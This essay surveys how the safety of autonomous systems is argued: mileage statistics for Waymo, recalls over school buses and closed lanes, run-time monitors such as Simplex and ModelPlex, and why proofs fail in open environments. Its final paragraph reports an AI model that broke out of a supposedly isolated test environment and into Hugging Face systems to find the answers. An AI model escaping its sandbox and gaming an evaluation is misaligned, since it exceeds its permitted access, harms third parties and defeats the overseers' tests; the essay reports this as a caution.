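Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. The calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of hours. It finds the distance n that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering without a death:

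(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover enough miles to show that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety this way before releasing the cars.

The figure assumes that nobody dies. Under the report's formula for tests with failures, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

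*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect either figure, because the 275 million comes from exact probabilities and the normal distribution works well for 96 deaths. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. By its figures, this would lengthen the test by about 9%.

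### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators of driverless cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it divides the number of cars in police-reported crashes by the miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then raises the human injury figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

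Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a quiet district and six in a busy one, and drive equally far in each, so their average is four. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles in the busy district, the fair comparison is a human rate of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.

After these adjustments, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67. Over the whole distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had about 1,024 such crashes, while Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the numbers are about 58 and 3, or 95% fewer. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

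Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and Waymo does not apply the correction to serious crashes. An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, also supports the overall result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers overall, but higher in Austin. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

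The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a taxi that is safer than average is not necessarily safer than an alert driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's taxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The taxis had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

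The data also provide no evidence about driving in snow, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any. They are not adjusted for the time of day. They measure the whole service, including the staff who advise cars remotely in unusual situations. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where some of the most serious recent failures occurred.

### What the record says about deaths

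Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about three deaths. At least one fatal crash in this period involved a Waymo. Humanoid Liability reports that on 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died.

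This death counts in RAND's test even though the Waymo did nothing wrong. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate, at 95% confidence, is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of having at most one death over that distance. Waymo has not passed the test. To pass with one death, it would need to have driven about 435 million miles, and it has driven less than two-thirds of that.

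This test puts a small fleet at a disadvantage, however, because a death in a crash involving several vehicles counts in full against Waymo, while the national rate spreads it over the miles of all the vehicles. The national rate also includes motorcycles, freeways and rural roads. The large reduction in serious crashes makes it likely that Waymo's cars are less deadly too, but this is inferred from injuries, not deaths.

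The cut-off date leaves out a death in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

### When the software changes

All these figures add together miles driven by many versions of the software. The statistical test assumes a constant failure rate, but each new version may have a different one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made this objection to road testing when they proposed their safe-distance rules. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few miles per version for firm conclusions.

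How much the objection matters depends on the kind of crash. Quartz (2026) puts the total at over 220 million miles through March, so Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the following three months, or four million a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in four million miles, and Waymo's cars have averaged about three. One week of driving can therefore show whether a new version still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

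Showing that it is no deadlier would take at least 275 million miles without a death, or about 16 months at the same pace. Waymo released driverless software on 20 August 2025 and an urgent correction 11 weeks later, on 5 November. The company therefore has to estimate the risk of deaths from miles driven by earlier versions, and those miles count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the earlier ones. Evidence that it does has to come from simulation, track tests and analysis of what changed.

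### School buses and flooded roads

The August release shows how a small change can make miles driven on earlier software misleading. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped correctly and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses, but the new version predicted other vehicles' intentions differently and sometimes misidentified the taxi as blocking the bus.

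The fault did not occur in earlier versions of the software, so it did not show up in the miles driven with them. It did not appear in crash statistics either, because there were no collisions. Waymo found the cause after noticing that its cars were passing more school buses. It finished correcting the software on 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The cars had detected the buses but wrongly predicted what they would do. A proof that the cars followed the safe-distance rules would not have ruled this out, because those rules do not mention school buses and a car can pass one without coming too close to anything. But the missing rule is easy to state: a car must stay stopped while its software detects a school bus with flashing lights. If the planning software is simple enough to analyse, an attempt to prove that the August version follows this rule would have failed and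 revealed the fault.

Such a proof would cover only buses whose lights the software detects. NHTSA opened its investigation after a car approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it. If the software could not detect the lights from there, the proved rule would not have applied. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining Waymo's fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company installed it.

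The flooded-road recall also involved a hazard the car had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road identified water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing without stopping.

A braking proof like the robot's would have ruled this out only if its specification treated deep water as an obstacle. If the environment model contained only solid obstacles on a firm road, the proof would have been valid but irrelevant here, since a car can lose control in deep water without hitting anything.

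As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped operating at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Bak and Tran similarly restricted aircraft speeds to obtain a proof for ACAS Xu. A narrower operating domain makes a safety claim easier to support, but Waymo's relies on weather data and maps to predict where the water will be.

### Closed freeway lanes

A car can enter a lane closed off by cones without violating any rule about safe distances if the lane is empty where the car enters. The danger comes from workers and machines farther along.

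In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars after its cars had entered closed ramps or lanes at least 13 times, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp because the software did not recognize them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognize the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

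Even if engineers had proved that the car never enters a lane it has recognized as closed, this would not have stopped the Phoenix cars, because they had not recognized the closure. To rule out those entries, engineers would have had to prove that the software recognizes every closure, and no known method can prove that.

A car can also have the wrong priorities. If it must never enter a closed lane and must always avoid a hazard ahead, it may face a situation in which it cannot do both. Trying to prove that the car always follows both rules would reveal the conflict, but people would have to decide which rule comes first. The safe-distance rules avoid such conflicts by design.

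These incidents also weaken the mileage calculation, which treats each mile as an independent trial. Five of the Phoenix cars made the mistake on the same day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, whereas human drivers make different ones. A fleet could therefore drive safely for many miles and then have several serious crashes in a single day.

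Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The new version slowed down when it detected a possible work zone and gave work zones more priority over other hazards. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars entered a lane that workers had closed with cones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) places these cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

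The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) writes that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A model that treats police cars as ordinary slow vehicles permits overtaking them if there is enough room, even when their formation is an order not to pass.

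On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt of the year in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. On 19 November, the company filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that it was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

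### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars handle intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software correction on 6 November.

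An officer's signal to stop remains in force when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Train drivers on New York's Flushing line had a similar problem, because they lost sight of a signal shortly before reaching it. A proof could cover the hidden officer if the model kept the last command in force until the officer changed it. If the model instead assumed that an officer who is giving orders is always visible, the proof would allow the car to move off. That assumption would be the error, and someone reviewing a written list of assumptions might have noticed it.

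### What road rules ask for

The rules for automated cars require evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable within the operational design domain that the manufacturer declares, not a proof over every sensor input. A typical domain, such as "freeways in dry weather", limits where the car drives but does not list what it may meet there, which includes every possible police formation and arrangement of cones.

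ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The flooded road is an example, since the sensors and computer worked as designed. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Nobody can list the unknown hazards, so the standard requires evidence that the risk from them is acceptably low.

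UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough. A claim such as "the car stays out of closed lanes" would need supporting claims about recognizing cones, updating maps and responding when either fails. A formal proof can be evidence for one of these claims. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, and for measurements during operation to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

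Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases a new configuration, to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Federal law does not require the company to get approval before the release. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. States such as California also require permits.

European countries approve vehicles before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. These systems must be free of unreasonable risk and must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation makes this precise. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is greater than:

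v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in m/s. The formula allows a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the difference is 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. Like the safe-distance rules, the formula covers a whole range of situations, but approval authorities check it with tests and audits, not a proof. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving.

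The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, also require the absence of unreasonable risk. They suggest a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing on the road that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The rules therefore also accept simulation, track tests and audits of the manufacturer's safety processes as evidence.

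## Run-time monitors: checking the assumptions during operation

If engineers proved an autonomous system's main controller correct, they would have to repeat the proof after every change to it. Many engineers therefore leave the main controller unproved and add a run-time monitor, a small program that checks the controller's commands during operation and switches to a simple backup when a command could lead to an accident. They then need to prove only the monitor and the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a proof holds whatever the main controller does. The proof therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and it remains valid when engineers replace the controller.

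### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe. A switching condition determines which controller is in charge. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, cites the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a second one that uses the control laws of the older and simpler 747.

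The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. Designers therefore work out a recovery region, which contains only states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe, and set the monitor to switch before the machine leaves it.

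Suppose a neural network drives the braking robot and can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². The backup brakes at 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the robot after another 0.1 seconds under the network's control. At a speed of v, the network may drive on only if the sensor reading is greater than:

0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/10 + 0.5 metres

The first two terms sum to the farthest the robot can travel before the next check. The third is its stopping distance from the highest speed it can reach by then, and the last allows for sensor error. At 10 m/s, the limit is about 11.9 m. If braking began only 9.5 m from the obstacle, the robot would hit it at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 9.5) = √5, or about 2.2 m/s.

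The invariant is that the backup can still stop the robot in time. The monitor lets the network keep driving only if the check guarantees that the invariant will also hold at the next reading. Otherwise the backup brakes, and the invariant guarantees that it has enough room to stop. Both guarantees hold whatever the network does within its acceleration limit.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that even the backup controller does not have to be proven safe. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that should leave the machine permanently safe, and the monitor checks this sequence before allowing the advanced controller's next command. If the check fails, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In simulations with a backup modelled on ACAS Xu, several F-16s avoided collisions even though both controllers were faulty. The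 monitor still has to predict the aircraft's motion correctly.

### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force has used this kind of monitor on F-16 fighters since late 2014. Sharp turns can make a pilot lose consciousness, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot plays the role of the advanced controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts collisions from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

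Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to prevent collisions but activate only when necessary, so the system waits until the last moment. Suppose an F-16 dives at 45 degrees at 800 ft/s and takes one second to roll its wings level. It loses about 570 ft during the roll and another 1,400 ft while it pulls up at 5 g. The system must therefore act at least 1,970 ft above the ground, and the aircraft loses another 570 ft for every second of delay.

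In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while the instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

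Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated these figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel will install it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

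These saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they do not show how often it failed to prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. Lockheed Martin supports its case with flight tests, which began in 2009, and the system's service record, but does not mention a formal proof. Any proof would have to assume that the terrain map is accurate, so it would not cover a mast built after the survey.

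Auto GCAS takes full control from the pilot, whereas the system described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blends the pilot's command with the backup's. It continually predicts what would happen if the backup took over now, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. If the pilot commands 8 g and the backup commands 1 g, with equal weight, the aircraft pulls 4.5 g.

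The researchers tested it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and location. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break them. The mathematical guarantee covers only a model of the aircraft, and the flights provide some evidence that the model is accurate enough.

### ModelPlex: deriving the checks from the proof

A monitor can also check whether the model is still accurate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to derive these checks from the safety proof.

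Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The proved model allows only flows that cannot overfill the tank before the next measurement:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If the tank holds 100 litres, contains 99.5 and has one second until the next measurement, the controller may add at most 0.5 litres per second. A monitor that checked only whether the level was above 100 litres would react after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex instead produces three monitors:

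- The controller monitor checks each command against the formula. If the controller asks for 0.8 litres per second, a proved fallback replaces the command.
- The model monitor checks whether the tank behaved as predicted. If the level was 99 litres and the flow was 0.5 litres per second, it should be 99.5 a second later. A reading of 99.7 means that water is entering from elsewhere, or that a valve or sensor is faulty.
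- The prediction monitor allows for a limited deviation in advance. If up to 0.1 litres per second may enter unnoticed, the largest permitted flow at 99.5 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.4 litres per second.

The prover derives the model monitor from the statement that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. It simplifies this statement to arithmetic on the measured values, which a computer can evaluate quickly. Whenever the measurements pass this check, the safety proof applies to what the real system has just done.

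The guarantee about what happens next requires a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that without such a limit, the monitor can still detect a deviation when it takes a measurement, but the fallback may not prevent an accident.

A monitor can detect a false assumption too late, as it would for the braking robot on ice. When the robot brakes 10 m from the obstacle, its speed falls by only 0.2 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds instead of the assumed 0.5 m/s. A model monitor would detect this immediately, but the robot needs 25 m to stop. The designers could make the robot test its brakes briefly while it is still 30 m away, so that the monitor would detect the false assumption while the robot has enough room to stop even on ice.

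In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended ModelPlex to produce verified executable programs, which they tried on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, and the monitors check this during operation.

### What a monitor for cars would need

A monitor depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. Jeannin and colleagues discussed using their proved safe regions to check the advice of the aircraft system ACAS X in flight. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built such a backup in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. It steps in at the last moment at which safe advice is still available. They simulated encounters in which ACAS X had given advice that allowed a collision although safe advice existed. The backup prevented every near mid-air collision as long as sensor errors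 stayed within the limits assumed in the proof.

The researchers then set the backup to expect perfect sensors and added the noise that ACAS X's developers had used in their simulations. Near mid-air collisions still occurred in about 45% of these encounters, down from about 90%. In one encounter, the noise made the horizontal distance to the other aircraft appear to grow from 50 ft to 800 ft within seconds.

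Cars have a harder perception problem because they have to recognize many kinds of object. Chow and colleagues, most of them at MIT, argue that a monitor for a car must meet three requirements:

- It must be verifiable, which means small and simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- It must be honest, which means that it intervenes only when necessary.
- It must be sound, which means that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of ordinary conditions.

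They conclude that a conventional monitor cannot be honest, sound and verifiable at once. Automatic emergency braking can use radar to detect a car ahead, but it is not sound because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that enforces the safe-distance rules of RSS can be honest and sound, but it relies on the car's entire perception system, which is too complex to verify.

In falling snow, lidar pulses reflect off the flakes, so a simple monitor that brakes for any nearby reflection would stop the car on an empty road. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the reflections are nearby, it can miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell snow from a motorcycle needs complex software of its own.

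### Certified control: evidence that is easy to check

Chow and colleagues propose that the main system should do the difficult work and give the monitor evidence that its command is safe. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. The main system sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the sensor readings that support it and, if needed, an interpretation of those readings. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system cannot forge them.

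To drive straight ahead, the main system selects lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that a pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane and that the gaps between them are small enough. If the main system mistakes a branch for snow and discards its reflections, it leaves a gap where the branch is, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

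The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti when the road was clear, and it stopped the car when the main system wrongly filtered out the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the part of the main system that produced the certificate.

The permitted gap determines which obstacles the certificate rules out. With one setting, the certificate ruled out anything at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph, so it could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A smaller gap requires more points and takes longer to check. The lidar scanned only 16 rows, so a thin horizontal obstacle, such as a parking barrier, could fall between two of them.

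Chow and colleagues also built certificates for lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, a normal lane's width apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from cars driven with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several errors. However, it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars blocked the view. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

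A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking, so a third certificate adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor rejected the false line. However, the main system still calculated where the ground was, and the monitor could not check that calculation.

With certified control, engineers therefore no longer have to trust much of the perception software, but they still have to trust the sensors. A signature only confirms where a reading came from, so an incorrect reading can still be validly signed. The false angles of attack on Qantas flight 72 came from a genuine sensor unit and would have had a valid signature. The lidar certificate also shows only that a lane is empty. A Waymo entering an empty freeway lane that workers had closed with cones could have produced a valid certificate.

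### Shields for uncertain perception

Another approach is to let the perception system report several possible states and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with a shield, a monitor that removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses one. Conformal prediction produces the set of possible states, which contains the true state with a chosen probability.

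Suppose a taxiing aircraft may go left, go right or continue straight. Near the left edge of the taxiway, the shield permits only "right", and near the right edge only "left". If the camera image is too unclear to rule out either edge, no action is safe in both cases. The researchers call this being "stuck".

They tested the shield with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, dividing its position and heading into 15 states. They calculated the probability that the robot would leave the taxiway, turn too far or get stuck within 30 steps. Requiring the set to contain the true state with a higher probability reduced failures but made the robot get stuck more often. At 95%, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that trusted a single estimate. At higher probabilities, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

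The researchers proved a limit on the total risk only for perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. If the shield permits actions with a risk of up to λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most:

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest shield tested had λ = 0.1. Over 30 steps, the formula then gives an upper limit on the risk of about 96%, which guarantees almost nothing, although the actual risk may be much lower. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over the same 30 steps, λ would have to be about one in 3,000. The paper leaves the corresponding proof for imperfect perception to future work.

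### Layers of guards and the problem of stopping

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody understands AI components well enough to establish that they will hardly ever fail. They recommend trusting these components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler systems that guard against their failures. They concede that a guard for a self-driving car often needs AI to perceive other vehicles. They therefore recommend giving such a guard its own, simpler guard, and building the last layer with conventional engineering that people can analyse thoroughly.

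Extra guards help much less if they tend to fail together. Fog that causes errors in the main system may also blind the first guard, which then adds no protection. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of different designs, but no feasible test could show that very reliable guards fail independently. Butler and Finelli found the same for redundant software.

The guards also need a safe action to take when they intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which can fail safely by halting because the signalling system keeps other trains away. A car that stops in a freeway lane has no such protection. Chow and colleagues call emergency braking on a highway with no obstacle "clearly unacceptable". They do not consider handing control to a human driver reliable either, because people's attention lapses when they have little to do. An aircraft that has to land immediately may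 have no runway within reach.

Proving that a backup is safe requires a set of states in which the machine can remain safely. Level flight counts as safe for an F-16 only until the fuel runs low, and standing still counts as safe for a car only if the model assumes that other drivers will avoid it. The "passive safety" proved for ground robots avoids this problem by requiring only that the robot is not moving when a collision happens. To guarantee more, a car's backup might have to drive to the shoulder, which would require finding the shoulder and checking that nobody is on it.

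## Why an open environment limits what can be proved

In an open environment, engineers cannot list in advance all the objects and events that matter. A car looking for an empty road shoulder, for example, has to recognize anything that might be standing there. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*, Hager, Bryant and colleagues (2017) considered it impossible to anticipate every situation a self-driving car might meet, though they thought engineers might still verify certain bounds on its performance.

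Five general arguments explain why proof is limited in such an environment, and they differ greatly in how much they rule out.

### Situations that the sensors cannot tell apart

A controller can act only on what its sensors have reported so far. If two situations produce the same sensor history and no action is safe in both, then no controller is safe in both.

Because the history is the same in both situations, the controller chooses the same action in both, and that action is unsafe in at least one of them. A controller that chooses at random still has at least a 50% chance of making an unsafe choice in one of the situations, because every action is unsafe in at least one of them and the two chances therefore add up to at least 100%.

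Car radars can face this problem. *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) says most of them measure horizontal direction better than height. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), this makes it hard to distinguish an object the car can drive under, such as a bridge or sign gantry, from a stationary obstacle in its path. The paper cites a survey in which Tesla customers reported "phantom braking", some of it caused by overhead structures.

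Suppose a car whose only sensor is a forward-facing radar drives at 30 m/s in a single lane and receives an echo from 100 m ahead. In one situation, the echo comes from a stopped lorry, and the road behind the car is empty. The car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more to stop in time. In the other situation, the echo comes from an overhead sign, and a van is following so closely that it will hit the car if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². The radar input is the same in both situations, but no braking rate is safe in both, so no software can make the car safe in both.

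Another sensor, such as a camera, can make the two histories different. Sometimes the radar alone is enough if the software uses more than one echo. Part of the signal bounces off the road and, as the car approaches, alternately strengthens and weakens the direct echo. The higher the object, the faster the echo fluctuates. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) uses this effect to estimate height and reports that earlier researchers had used it to distinguish bridges from stationary vehicles. The method works only within a certain range of distances.

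The car could also have approached more slowly. At 24 m/s, it can stop within 96 m by braking at only 3 m/s², which is safe in both situations.

Ambiguity is therefore harmless as long as some action is safe either way. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot learns its height only once, from a beacon whose reading is exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, and it never finds out which. But if it updates the reading as it moves and steers until the updated reading is 1.5, its true height is either 0.5 or 2.5, and it passes through a door in both cases. The paper's tool, Verena, searches for such strategies automatically. It solved 29 of 30 test problems, in each case either finding a safe strategy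 or proving that none exists.

Real sensors rarely give exactly the same readings in two situations, so Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend the argument to readings that differ only slightly. Consider a monitor that decides whether the car may drive on. Let β be the chance that it wrongly refuses when the echo comes from a sign, and α the chance that it wrongly permits driving on when the echo comes from a lorry. Let δ be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of anything the monitor can observe. Then:

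α + β + δ ≥ 1

The probability of any decision can differ by at most δ between the two situations. If δ is 0.2 and the monitor lets the vehicle drive on for 95% of signs, it also lets it drive on for at least 75% of lorries. To reduce the share of lorries to 1% without stopping for more signs, engineers would need sensors with a δ of at least 0.94.

This limit applies to every controller, however intelligent, but only where such a pair of situations exists. Wan and colleagues point out that it does not apply if the designers can rule out one of the two situations in advance. For example, a shuttle can brake for every echo if its route has no bridges or overhead signs.

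### A formal account of the world is another model

To rule out every dangerous pair of situations, engineers need to know which situations can occur. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that engineers cannot learn this from proof alone.

A proof guarantees nothing about conditions that its environment model leaves out. Proof alone cannot show that the model includes every relevant condition, because that would require comparing the model with a formal description of the world, which would be another model.

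If the braking robot's designers assume that it can brake at only 2 m/s², the proof covers an icy floor. But if the floor also slopes down towards the obstacle at 5%, the slope reduces the braking by another 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, the robot starts braking 25 m away, needs about 33 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. The designers can add slopes to the model only if somebody thinks of them. Krentsel and colleagues write that adding detail "moves the boundary of the model" without establishing that nothing important remains outside it.

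Real-world testing cannot fully cover what a proof leaves out. There are too many conditions to test, some are too dangerous, and the world keeps changing. The system itself may cause some of these changes. For example, pedestrians may start stepping out in front of autonomous cars that they know will stop.

Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for worlds with explicit bounds. Suppose engineers want to prove only that an 8-bit adder outputs (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. There are 65,536 pairs, and fixed logical rules describe the circuit, so nothing relevant to this property is missing from the model. But to prove how fast the adder works, or what it does when it overheats, they would have to extend the model and could again leave something out.

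Many useful systems fall between the adder and a car in traffic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds the clearest successes in constrained settings, such as closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly limit the surroundings and the tasks. A warehouse floor can still get wet, but the warehouse operator can inspect and dry it.

Omissions matter more when a system searches for better results. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that its evaluators assumed was isolated. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the model exploited an unknown flaw in the software the environment used to obtain program packages, reached the internet, and broke into production systems at the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A proof that the model could do no harm inside the isolated environment would not have applied,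 because it would have assumed the isolation.

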